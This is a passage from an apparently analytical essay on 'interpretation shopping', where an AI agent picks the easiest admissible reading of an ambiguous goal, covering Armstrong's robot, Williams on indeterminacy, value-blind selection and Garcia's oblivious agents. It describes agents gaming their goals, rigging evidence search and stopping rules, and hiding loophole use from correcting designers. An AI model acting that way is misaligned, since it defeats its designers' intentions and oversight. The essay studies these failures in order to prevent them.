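The first two premises are enough for the weaker conclusion, that the agent may choose the easiest reading. If nothing counts against any of the readings, nothing counts against the easiest one. The stronger conclusion, that the agent should choose it, also needs the third premise. Until the agent settles on a reading, it has no definite goal, so one can't object that shopping is a bad way to pursue its goal.

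### What makes readings equally valid

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to invite Chris to a meeting, and two people named Chris work there. The manager meant one of them, but the assistant can't tell which. Although the two readings are equally likely, one is wrong, and that is a reason not to just invite whichever Chris sits nearer. Premise 2 is therefore false when one reading is right but the agent doesn't know which.

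If the manager instead says that either Chris will do, the assistant does nothing wrong by inviting the nearer one. This is ordinary efficiency rather than interpretation shopping, like the sugar seller's delivery of the smallest cargo its contract allowed.

The argument matters most when no fact makes one reading right and nobody has said that either will do. Philosophers call this indeterminacy. Whether carbon-14 counts towards diamond may be an example.

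Even here, premise 1 is harder to establish than it looks. On de Blanc's measure of fit, two readings tie after a change of world model if they preserve the old model's predictions equally well. But people usually have a goal for a purpose, and a reading can preserve every prediction without serving that purpose. If the designers wanted diamond for jewellery, carbon-14's radioactivity would be a reason to exclude it, but the measure doesn't take the diamond's intended use into account.

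### Favouring one goal completely

An agent that never shops may still neglect every reading but one, which is a common complaint about shopping. In *When Goodharting Is Optimal*, Armstrong describes a robot in a row of three squares. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to a reward function that gives one point for each turn in the left square, and 49.9 per cent to one that gives the same for the right square. Because it can't find out which is correct, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

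Over 100 turns, starting on the left, the robot can expect 50.1 points if it stays put but only about 25 if it keeps walking back and forth, because it then spends half its turns in the middle. Staying put looks unfair, since the right-hand goal gets nothing despite being only 0.2 percentage points less probable. Armstrong replies that someone who cared only about that goal would have agreed to the policy in advance, if they thought each goal equally likely to turn out the more probable one. They would have had an even chance of 100 points instead of a certain 25. But a robot that spent the first half of its time on the left and the second half on the right would waste only one turn and could expect 49.5 points, almost as many as by staying put.

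A defender of shopping could use Armstrong's reasoning, although the two goals in his example are equally easy. Suppose an agent can serve only one of two readings, and nobody knows yet which will be easier. The easier one will score 1 if the agent serves it, and the harder one 0.2. Someone who cares only about reading 1 can expect 0.5 if the agent always serves the easier reading, but only 0.3 if it picks a reading at random. The figures are the same for someone who cares only about reading 2, so both would want the agent to serve the easier reading.

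This is a better defence of easy readings than the original argument, but it fails if people can tell in advance which reading will be harder. Nobody who wants "fit" to mean able to run a marathon would agree to a policy of always choosing the easier reading. Armstrong suspects that what people really want will often be harder to optimise than its substitutes. He also worries that an agent that prefers simple goals would give the true goal too low a probability.

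The defence also does not support choosing a trivial reading, one that is satisfied whatever the agent does. The vote favours the reading to which the agent's work adds most, and the work adds nothing to a trivial reading, although that reading is the easiest. Even someone who cares only about the trivial reading therefore has no objection if the agent works on the other one.

With fixed weights, a small change to the example can also make complete favouritism a mistake. Suppose Armstrong's robot finds another square that scores 0.7 a turn under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Staying there is worth 0.60 a turn, compared with 0.501 in the left square, so the robot compromises. A shopper would ignore the new square, because adopting either goal outright lets it score 1 a turn. Armstrong also considers a variant in which a turn in either of the original squares becomes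 very gradually less valuable as the robot spends more turns there, so the robot should keep returning to both.

In a comment that includes *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah points out that the example is also limited by its assumption that the robot can't learn more about its goal. If the robot could learn more, it would almost always do worse by treating the most likely goal as settled.

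### When no fact settles the reading

Armstrong's robot is uncertain about a fact, but the philosopher J. R. G. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks what someone should do when there is no fact to be uncertain about. His example uses Peter van Inwagen's imaginary machine, the Cabinet. A man called Alpha goes in and Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers him an investment that would use up the money for his farewell party but make Omega rich.

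| Alpha's choice | Value if Alpha is Omega | Value if he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had an even chance of surviving, he could average the columns and invest, since investing would average 0 and not investing −40. In Williams's view, Alpha can't combine the columns this way when his survival is indeterminate.

Williams calls each way of settling the matter a "sharpening", which corresponds to a reading of a goal. He considers a rule, Caprice, that permits any action that is best under at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either invest or reject. Caprice doesn't restrict how Alpha picks between sharpenings. Williams mentions an optimist who always takes the action with the highest value under any sharpening, and this optimist is an interpretation shopper.

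Williams also provides the best support for premise 2. Suppose a critic tells Alpha that investing was irrational. The criticism is true under one sharpening and false under the other, so the critic must be favouring one without grounds. Alpha therefore has "immunity from neutral rational criticism". Williams compares this immunity to that of an act that the law doesn't punish, whether or not it is legal.

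An agent that chooses the easiest of equally valid readings can still act irrationally if its action is wrong under every reading. For example, an agent that can rig its learning may accept a score one point lower under every reading to secure an easy one, which is irrational whichever reading is right. The way an agent makes a choice can also be unacceptable even if the choice itself is acceptable. An employer may hire either of two equally good candidates, but not because one of them offered a bribe.

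Williams prefers a stricter rule, Randomize. Under this rule, if 30 per cent of the sharpenings favour investing, Alpha should invest with a probability of 30 per cent. With the numbers from Armstrong's example, a robot that was uncertain would go left every time. If the matter were indeterminate and 50.1 per cent of the sharpenings favoured left, a robot following Randomize would go left in about 501 of every 1,000 trials.

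Williams's rule Randomize excludes the optimist, but he doesn't prove that the optimist is irrational. He adds the rule because he wants to model an agent whose choices vary when it faces the same indeterminate case repeatedly, and Caprice doesn't guarantee this. He sketches a reason for wanting such a model, which is that someone who always invests acts exactly as he would if he were sure of being Omega, so in practice he treats an indeterminate matter as settled. The same is true of an agent that always acts on the easy reading.

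Choosing afresh at every step can go badly. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal and refund half the money. Accepting the offer makes sense if Alpha isn't Omega. But investing and then cancelling leaves him 5 points worse off than rejecting the deal at the start, whether he is Omega or not. Williams's solution is that each action rules out the sharpenings under which it was wrong, and each later choice must be best under a sharpening that remains.

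This would restrain a shopper even under Caprice. In the earlier example with three actions, the shopper abandoned reading 1 as soon as action A became unavailable. If it had already done something that was right only under reading 1, it would have to keep that reading. Williams describes two ways to understand this commitment. Alpha may simply be keeping track of what he has done so that his actions don't conflict. Or he may really be making up his mind by acting, although he knows his judgement is arbitrary. Williams is attracted to the second account but thinks it more controversial.

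Williams's model also rules out compromise. Suppose a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and doctors can give an expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If the doctors were unsure whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the model rules out the cheap treatment, because it isn't the best option for a living patient or for a dead one. The model would rule out the robot's compromise square for the same reason.

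Alpha is also not allowed to let a coin decide, even if the broker pays him a little to do so, because under each sharpening he would do better to take the best action. So he has to choose at random without deciding to randomise. Williams finds this "both intriguing and puzzling". It is at least as reasonable to take these results as evidence against the model.

Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams, 2017) compares three kinds of view about what people should do when it is indeterminate what they morally ought to do. Bales (2017) asks when an option is worth choosing if it is indeterminate whether it is permissible. The paper gives a counterexample to two existing accounts and proposes two others.

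### Readings that are on a par

Some ties may not involve indeterminacy. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. Someone torn between careers in law and philosophy would probably still be torn if the law firm raised its offer by $100. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have decided it.

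Parity weakens the case that an agent should choose the easiest reading. If two readings are exactly equal, even a slight difference in ease makes the easier one better. If they are on a par, a slight difference doesn't have to make either one better, and the agent may choose the harder reading just as reasonably. A large difference might still be decisive. Chang's view is compatible with the weaker conclusion that the agent may choose the easier reading.

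When readings are on a par, a person may also be able to commit to one of them. Chang's *Do We Have Normative Powers?* examines whether people can create reasons by an act of will. If they can, someone who commits to a demanding reading gains a reason to keep it, and she would be ignoring that reason if she dropped the reading once it became hard.

Philosophers dispute whether parity is a separate phenomenon. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible" and argues that parity makes a practical difference that neither equality nor incomparability can make. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* replies that the features Chang finds in choices between conflicting values also appear in cases of indeterminacy where no values conflict. If he is right, a choice between conflicting values is a choice under indeterminacy, and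 his ban on compromise applies to it too.

### Whether ease is a reason to have a goal

Premise 3 seems obvious when the goal is fixed. If Ann wants an apple, it is better that she gets one. But the permissive argument uses the premise to decide what the goal should be.

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke examines the same step in preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is good if it maximises the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. You can satisfy a preference by changing the world to match it or by changing the preference to match the world, and nothing in the theory favours the first method. Zinke thinks the second is sometimes right. For example, if a teenager with a terrible voice wants to be a pop star, her parents may do well to interest her in painting instead.

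But the theory also approves of a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want whatever is already the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine would make her want very strongly for it to have died on a Tuesday. Most people also want to keep the preferences they have, but Zinke argues that the machine could change that wish first. Zinke suggests satisfying people's actual preferences where possible and changing them only where it isn't. But the justification for this rule would have to come from something other than preference utilitarianism, such as the value of autonomy.

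A shopper doesn't go as far as the machine, since it chooses only among admissible readings of a goal it already has. If the goal really is indeterminate, Zinke's rule wouldn't exclude any of those readings. But the machine shows what is wrong with using premise 3 to choose a goal. If a high score were a good enough reason to adopt a goal, it would also be a reason to adopt a trivial goal that wasn't an admissible reading.

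The premise also depends on a standard outside all the readings. Suppose one plan scores 1 under reading 1 and 0 under reading 2, and another scores 0 and 0.6. The first plan is better under reading 1, and the second is better under reading 2. Calling the first plan better overall because 1 is more than 0.6 requires a standard that neither reading provides. A common scale doesn't provide it either, because it measures how fully the agent achieves each goal, not whether the goal was worth achieving. The reasons for having the goal could supply a standard, but they might favour the harder reading.

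Another objection is that ease is the wrong kind of reason. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that the earth is flat, you would have a reason to want the belief, but no evidence that it was true. Similarly, ease gives an agent a reason to want a reading to be the right one, but it isn't normally evidence of what the goal was. (It can be, as when the price of chicken showed what a seller would have agreed to.)

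Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, makes a related argument against some people who adjust their preferences to what they can get. In one example, a commuter cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than its elegant interior because she drives a long way to work, then learns that the efficient car is unavailable. She can sensibly buy the elegant one, but she has no reason to decide that efficiency matters less, since her commute hasn't changed. Eftekhari thinks people make the same error when they change what their reasons mean because an option is unavailable.

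This is a strong objection to an agent that claims to have discovered that its goal was easy all along. It is weaker against an agent that admits the goal's meaning was never settled and says it is choosing one now, because that agent isn't replacing an old meaning with a new one.

Other philosophers are more tolerant of adaptive preferences. Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that if these preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, defends adaptive preferences that a person would endorse on reflection. He is replying to Ben Colburn, who considers a preference defective if it was formed through influences hidden from the person who has it. Bruckner thinks Colburn fails to show this, since someone might learn what really caused her taste for ice cream and keep it anyway. But he says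 that if he revised his earlier defence of adaptive preferences, he would state explicitly that the reflection must cover how a preference arose as well as what it is for.

By this test, people may choose an easy reading if they can admit that they chose it for its ease and still endorse it. The woman who decided that "fluent" means able to order dinner might be embarrassed to admit this. But the test relies on a person's own standards, so someone with low standards would pass easily, as would an artificial agent built to approve of interpretation shopping.

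### A resolution, an order and a seed bank

Suppose a man resolves to get fit without deciding what that means. It could mean running ten kilometres or swimming two. The goal is his own, so he doesn't need anyone's permission to make it more precise. He made the resolution because he gets out of breath on the stairs. Either reading would help with that, so he can reasonably choose swimming because there is a pool next door. He can't reasonably decide that "fit" means able to walk to his car, because he would still get out of breath on the stairs.

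Suppose he pays for a year at the pool, and then a colleague offers to drive him to a running track. Under Williams's rule, he would have to stick with swimming. That seems too strict if running would now help him just as much for less effort, though the rule would stop him from paying for a new sport every month.

The second case is an employee whose manager tells her to clean up the customer list and then leaves for the day. He might want her to remove the duplicates, which takes an hour, or to check every address, which takes two days and would also expose the duplicates. He probably had one of these in mind, so she should ask him. If she can't reach him, she has to weigh the risks. Suppose removing the duplicates is worth 1 to the company if that is what he meant and 0.1 if it isn't. Checking the addresses is worth 1 either way, minus 0.3 for the extra time, which leaves 0.7. At even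 odds, removing the duplicates is worth only 0.55. She should do the easier job only if she thinks he is at least twice as likely to have meant it.

She counts ease only once, as working time saved. A shopper would compare a score of 1 under the first reading with 0.7 under the second, and remove the duplicates regardless of the odds.

Even if the manager had neither job in mind, he should be the one to decide what he wants. A manager who gives a vague order sometimes hands over that choice too, for instance by telling her to use her judgement. But he would expect her to use it for the company's benefit, so she still couldn't pick a reading just to save herself work. After a change of world model, a principal is even less likely to have handed over the choice, because nobody had distinguished the options when the goal was set.

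The hardest case is an artificial agent whose designers are gone. Suppose they told it to keep a collection of seeds alive. Its old model treated being alive as a single property, but its new one distinguishes being able to germinate from having intact DNA. Frozen seeds keep their DNA long after most have lost the ability to germinate. Regrowing the plants produces fresh seeds but loses some of the original DNA.

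| Plan | Score if "alive" means intact DNA | Score if it means able to germinate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Regrow everything | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Freeze some seeds and regrow the rest | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A shopper freezes everything, whereas an agent with equal fixed weights chooses the mixed plan. Caprice forbids the mixed plan and permits either of the others. Randomize gives each of the other two an even chance if half the sharpenings favour it.

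Having nobody to ask doesn't give the agent the designers' authority, just as the executors of a will have no right to choose a reading because it saves them work. The designers' records might show what they wanted the seeds for. If they wanted them only for planting, the two readings aren't equally valid, however well both fit the old model. If they wanted them for both planting and genetic research, the mixed plan serves both purposes, and it would be perverse to reject it because it is best for neither.

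If the records are lost but there are still people who could use the seeds, the agent can consider what those people need. If nobody is left who could ever use the seeds, the usual reasons for keeping them no longer apply, and neither do the usual objections to choosing the easy reading. The remaining disagreement is about whether satisfying a goal has any value apart from the reasons for having it. Those who think it does will say that the agent should freeze the seeds and score 0.98, while others will say that 0.98 is worth no more than 0.10, so it makes no difference what the agent does.

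Neither of them has to call the shopper irrational in that empty world, but they differ over the employee and the man on the stairs. If satisfying a goal is good in itself, the employee's tidy list of the wrong kind partly makes up for the unusable mailing, and the man's being "fit" enough to reach the car partly makes up for his being out of breath. These successes make up for nothing if a goal's value comes only from the reasons for having it.

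## Choosing a reading without seeing how easy it is

Designers don't have to decide whether satisfying a goal has value in itself. They can prevent interpretation shopping by making the agent choose a reading before it knows which one is easy. This is value-blind selection, and it has four steps:

1. List the candidate readings.
2. Score each one on fit alone.
3. If several tie, apply a tie-breaking rule chosen in advance.
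4. Only then work out how well each action would satisfy the goal.

De Blanc's method already scores readings on fit alone, but anyone with both the utilities and his tables of what each action does could calculate how easy each reading is to satisfy. Designers would therefore have to hide the utilities from the part of the agent that picks the reading. De Blanc also suggests an alternative in which designers give utilities for only some states of a single model and the agent generalises to the rest. The part that generalises would need to see the utilities, so designers would have to hide the effects of actions from it instead.

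### Two valves and a tie

De Blanc doesn't say what to do about ties. Suppose an agent looks after a water tank and its goal is to keep "the valve" shut. Its old model had one valve, but its new one has two, A and B. Both were shut whenever anyone checked, so they fit the old description equally well. Valve A has seized shut, and the agent can't open it. Valve B has begun to leak. It will be shut 80 per cent of the time if the agent keeps repairing it and 10 per cent otherwise. The repairs take effort worth 0.05 points.

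If "the valve" means A, the goal is trivial. The table shows what happens to valve B under different rules.

| Rule | What the agent does | Share of time valve B is shut |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest reading (shopping) | Nothing | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | Repairs B | 0.80 |
| Simplest reading, if that is A | Nothing | 0.10 |
| Simplest reading, if that is B | Repairs B | 0.80 |
| One random draw | Repairs B with probability 1/2 | 0.45 on average |

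An agent that keeps both readings and weights them equally expects 0.85 from repairing B and 0.55 from doing nothing, so it makes the repairs. A more cautious agent that wanted the best result under the less favourable reading would do the same.

An agent can choose the simplest reading without considering how easy it is to satisfy, but this may still favour easy readings, because undemanding goals often have short descriptions. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the readings. If the new model represents A as one part and B as an assembly of three, A will look simpler. A designer who knew which reading was easy could choose a language that gave it a short description.

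A random draw does worse than equal weights here because it gives up an action that satisfies both readings. But with a random draw, the agent never has to compare scores under different readings, so it doesn't need a common unit for them.

The draw has to be final. If the agent can draw again whenever it gets valve B, it will stop as soon as it gets A. Its chance of getting A at least once in k draws is

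1 − (1/2)ᵏ,

which is 75 per cent for two draws and 99.9 per cent for ten. No single draw takes ease into account, but the decision to draw again does. With the ten coins under lids, an agent that could draw 1,000 times would have a 62 per cent chance of finding the one map in 1,024 under which its goal is already satisfied.

Designers can prevent this by basing the draw on a number they recorded beforehand. They also need a rule for which changes to the agent's world model require a new draw. If the agent decides when to redraw, it can keep an easy reading through one change and use the next change to replace a hard one.

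### Plaintiffs and defendants

There is some evidence that people judge a dispute more fairly if they don't yet know which side they are on. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested this in 1995 with a mock lawsuit, described in Landeo (2014), *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Pairs of students played the two sides. They read the same testimony, police reports and maps, then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without an agreement cost them legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay the $30,560 that a real judge in Texas had awarded after reading the same material. The students didn't know this amount.

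Before negotiating, each student privately wrote down a fair settlement and a guess at the judge's award, with a small bonus for a close guess. Some students knew which side they were on before they read the case. Others learned their side only after reading the case and writing down both figures, so they interpreted the evidence before they knew which interpretation would suit them. The design is based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

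When students knew their roles from the start, the two sides disagreed more about what was fair and what the judge would award. They also settled less often, and took longer when they did. Earlier experiments had shown only that more biased pairs were less likely to settle, and something other than bias could have caused that. Here the researchers varied the amount of bias by changing when students learned their roles.

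The effect may be small. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlement was again less frequent when students knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect at all. They still called the replication successful, which seems generous. They also found that the effect on settlement came entirely from students weighing the legal arguments in their own favour. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

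One could instead try to correct the bias after people learn their interests. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students, who all knew their roles before reading the case materials. They asked roughly half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | Not asked to list weaknesses | Asked to list weaknesses |
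|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses at the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The difference is large, but it is only nine failed negotiations against one. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Listing weaknesses doesn't correct every kind of judgement. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) studied 468 law students who took one side of a personal injury case. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would decide, but not in their judgements of what settlement would be fair. The paper also cites a study of practising lawyers in real cases, where the method did not reduce overconfidence.

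When no fact favours either reading, choosing between them is more like judging whether a settlement is fair than predicting what a court will decide, because no later event can prove the choice wrong. If artificial agents resemble these students in this respect, which nobody has tested, it would be safer to keep the agent from learning how easy each reading is to satisfy than to ask it to correct for that knowledge later.

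The philosopher John Rawls used ignorance in a similar way in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. They still choose the principles they expect to be good for them, whereas a value-blind agent chooses the reading that fits best.

### Measurements with the answer hidden

Physicists have a similar problem when they analyse data. They have to decide which data to discard, and they usually have some idea of the result they expect. According to UBC's *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides, a researcher who can see how each decision affects the final answer may tend to make the choices that move it in a preferred direction, without this being obvious.

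Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* explains that in a blind analysis, researchers complete the measurement without looking at the answer. One method is to have the computer add the same secret number to every result. Suppose the result is 5.2 and the secret number is 3.7, so the researcher sees 8.9. If she corrects an error in her program and then sees 8.6, she knows that the correction lowered the result by 0.3, but not whether it brought the result closer to the value she expected. When she has finished checking for errors, she removes the secret number and accepts the result.

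This also keeps her from stopping her checks as soon as she likes the result. Richard Feynman told a story about physicists who measured the charge of the electron after Robert Millikan got a slightly wrong value. They searched harder for mistakes when their results were far from his than when they were close.

The evidence that blind analysis improves results is mostly indirect. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* reports "at least circumstantial evidence" that researchers' expectations affected past measurements. This is a reason to worry about bias, but it doesn't show how much blinding reduces it. The physicist Saul Perlmutter and the law professor Robert MacCoun have nevertheless urged biologists, psychologists and social scientists to adopt blind analysis, according to PsyPost's *blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*.

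Preregistration has a similar purpose. Researchers publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher measures five independent outcomes that each have a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success. If she can report whichever outcome looks best, she will have an apparent success 23 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if she has to name one outcome in advance. Preregistration lowers the rate only if she keeps to her plan.

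An agent's designers could preregister the tie-breaking rule and the number of draws, but not the readings themselves, because nobody can list them before the new world model exists. Blind analysis suits the readings better, since it lets researchers keep changing their methods after the data arrive, as long as they can't see the answer.

### Agents that don't know their purpose

Designers could try to hide the goal itself instead of how easy each reading is. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes "oblivious agents", which have a hidden utility function that they can't inspect or change. Such an agent can submit a possible state and receive a score, but once it has chosen an action, it forgets the score of the state it chose. It can't delete anything from its memory on purpose. Its total utility is the hidden score minus a penalty for whatever it knows about the hidden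 function.

Garcia expects the designers to correct the agent when it does something they dislike. The agent wants to avoid learning about its hidden function, and a correction would reveal something about it. The agent therefore has a reason to work out what the designers want and do that.

Suppose exploiting a loophole scores 10, the intended task scores 6, and a correction costs the agent 5. If the designers are certain to notice, the loophole is worth only 5 and the agent does the intended task. But if the agent has a probability P of hiding what it did, the loophole is worth

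10 − 5(1 − P),

which is more than 6 whenever P is above 20 per cent. Garcia's answer is that a large enough penalty will deter any agent that isn't completely certain of success. To deter an agent that is 99 per cent sure, the penalty would have to be at least 400. No fixed penalty would deter an agent that kept getting better at deception.

Garcia argues that the design works whatever the hidden function is, and works better as agents become more intelligent. He reports no experiments, and in 2024 he thought no agent yet understood other minds well enough to test the design. He acknowledges that an oblivious agent might try to change what its designers want.

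Even if the design worked, it wouldn't make the agent value-blind, because an agent can shop for interpretations using scores alone. With two valves, it could submit the state of A as the state of "the valve" and get a perfect score, then submit the state of B and get a lower one. It wouldn't need to know why the scores differed. After a change of world model, it would still have to translate the new states before submitting them.

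The penalty also gives the agent a reason not to ask the designers which valve they meant, if asking would reveal something about the hidden function. And if the designers are gone, like those of the seed bank, they can't correct the agent, so nothing deters it from using the loophole.

Value-blind selection requires that the component choosing the reading can't find out how well the agent could do under each one. The agent can still know exactly how its goal is worded.

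### Ways around the blindfold

An agent that can't see how easy each reading is to satisfy may still be able to favour easy readings at an earlier stage. For example, it could choose a new world model because that model allows an easy translation of its goal. Suppose eight models predict the agent's observations about equally well, and each independently has a one in four chance of leading to an easy reading. The chance that at least one of them does is 90 per cent. If the agent adopts such a model, it can then choose a reading without considering ease and still get an easy goal. To prevent this, designers would have to make the agent choose its model by predictive accuracy alone, with a tie-breaking rule for models as well.

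The agent could also search harder for evidence for some readings than for others. Suppose an easy reading and a hard one fit equally well, but the agent can only estimate their fit, and it keeps the highest estimate for each. If it makes ten independent estimates for the easy reading and one for the hard reading, the easy one will come out ahead ten times in eleven. With one estimate each, the easy one would come out ahead half the time.

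Even giving both readings equal effort doesn't help if the agent decides when to stop. Suppose it compares the two readings with a series of tests, and each test is equally likely to favour either. If it stops as soon as the easy reading has won more tests than the hard one, it has a 75 per cent chance of stopping within ten tests and a 92 per cent chance within a hundred. If it has to run exactly nine tests, the easy reading has a 50 per cent chance of winning. So designers should fix the number of tests, and how much effort each reading gets, before the agent begins.

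It is also hard to keep an agent from knowing things about itself. The students in the mock lawsuit couldn't have guessed their roles, because the researchers assigned them at random, but an agent that has looked after a water tank for years may already know that one valve never moves and the other leaks. Designers could have one part of the system choose the reading and another part act, but they would have to make the choice uninfluenceable. Otherwise the acting part might steer it, as in the two-part design that Rohin Shah described.

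### When a trivial reading is evidence

The main objection to value-blind selection is that it ignores relevant evidence. People seldom set a goal that will be satisfied whatever anyone does, so the fact that a reading is trivial is a reason to think nobody intended it.

Suppose valve A had already seized when the designers set the goal, and they knew it. Before considering this, the agent thinks they were equally likely to mean either valve. It also thinks they would have had a 5 per cent chance of setting the goal at all if they cared about A, and an 80 per cent chance if they cared about B. The probability that they meant A is then

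0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80),

or about 6 per cent. An agent that draws a reading at random has a 50 per cent chance of ending up with A.

When repairs take little effort, an agent with equal weights loses nothing by ignoring this evidence, because it repairs valve B anyway. But if the repairs take effort worth 0.40, the agent expects 0.50 from repairing B and 0.55 from doing nothing, so it does nothing. If it instead gives A a weight of only 6 per cent, it expects about 0.41 from the repairs and 0.15 from doing nothing, so it makes the repairs.

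The state of valve A, like the price of chicken in Judge Friendly's case, is evidence of what people meant only if they knew about it at the time. If the valve seized after the designers set the goal, its condition today is not evidence of which valve they had in mind.

People often ask for something that is already true because they want it to stay true, as when they hire a night watchman to keep locked doors locked. So if a reading makes the goal already satisfied, that is only weak evidence against the reading. The evidence is much stronger if the goal would stay satisfied whatever the agent did, because then there was no reason to give anyone the job.

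Letting an agent use a reading's ease as evidence for or against it is risky. If the agent treats difficulty as a sign that a reading is right, it may decide that its goal is to keep every valve in the building shut, and take resources from other work to do it. It could also argue that its designers knew it had little time and so must have meant the easy reading. That is sometimes true, but an agent shopping for an easy reading would also want to believe it.

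### A presumption or a question

A presumption against trivial readings would use some of this evidence with less risk. Before the agent broke a tie between readings, a separate checker would remove any reading under which every available action scored the same. The part that chooses the reading would receive only the remaining candidates. An agent shopping for an easy goal couldn't use the presumption to justify one, because it removes only the easiest readings.

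The presumption has drawbacks. Like the canon of effectiveness, it would let through a reading under which doing nothing scored 0.99 and hard work scored 1.00. It can also remove a reading the designers intended. If valve A seized only after they set the goal, they may well have meant A, and the agent would be repairing B needlessly. If the designers were equally likely to have meant A or B, and repairs took 0.40 off the score, removing A would lower the agent's expected score from 0.55 to 0.50.

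Asking the principal is usually better than either method. With the same odds and penalties, an agent that knew which valve the principal meant would do nothing if it was A, scoring 1.00, and repair B otherwise, scoring 0.40. Its average would be 0.70, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 0.15. The principal may also remember why the goal existed, or can decide now if the goal never distinguished between the valves.

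The agent could still phrase the question to get the answer it wants. "Which valve did you mean, A or B?" is fairer than "Valve A is secure, so is there anything else?" Designers could reduce this risk by having the agent write the question before it works out which reading is easier.

If the agent has nobody to ask, it should look for a record of when valve A seized. If the designers knew about it when they set the goal, the agent should discard that reading. Otherwise it should give both readings equal weight, or draw one at random if their scores have no common unit. When repairs cost 0.05, an agent with equal weights will fix valve B whatever the record shows. When they cost 0.40, it will fix valve B only if the record shows that the designers already knew A couldn't open.
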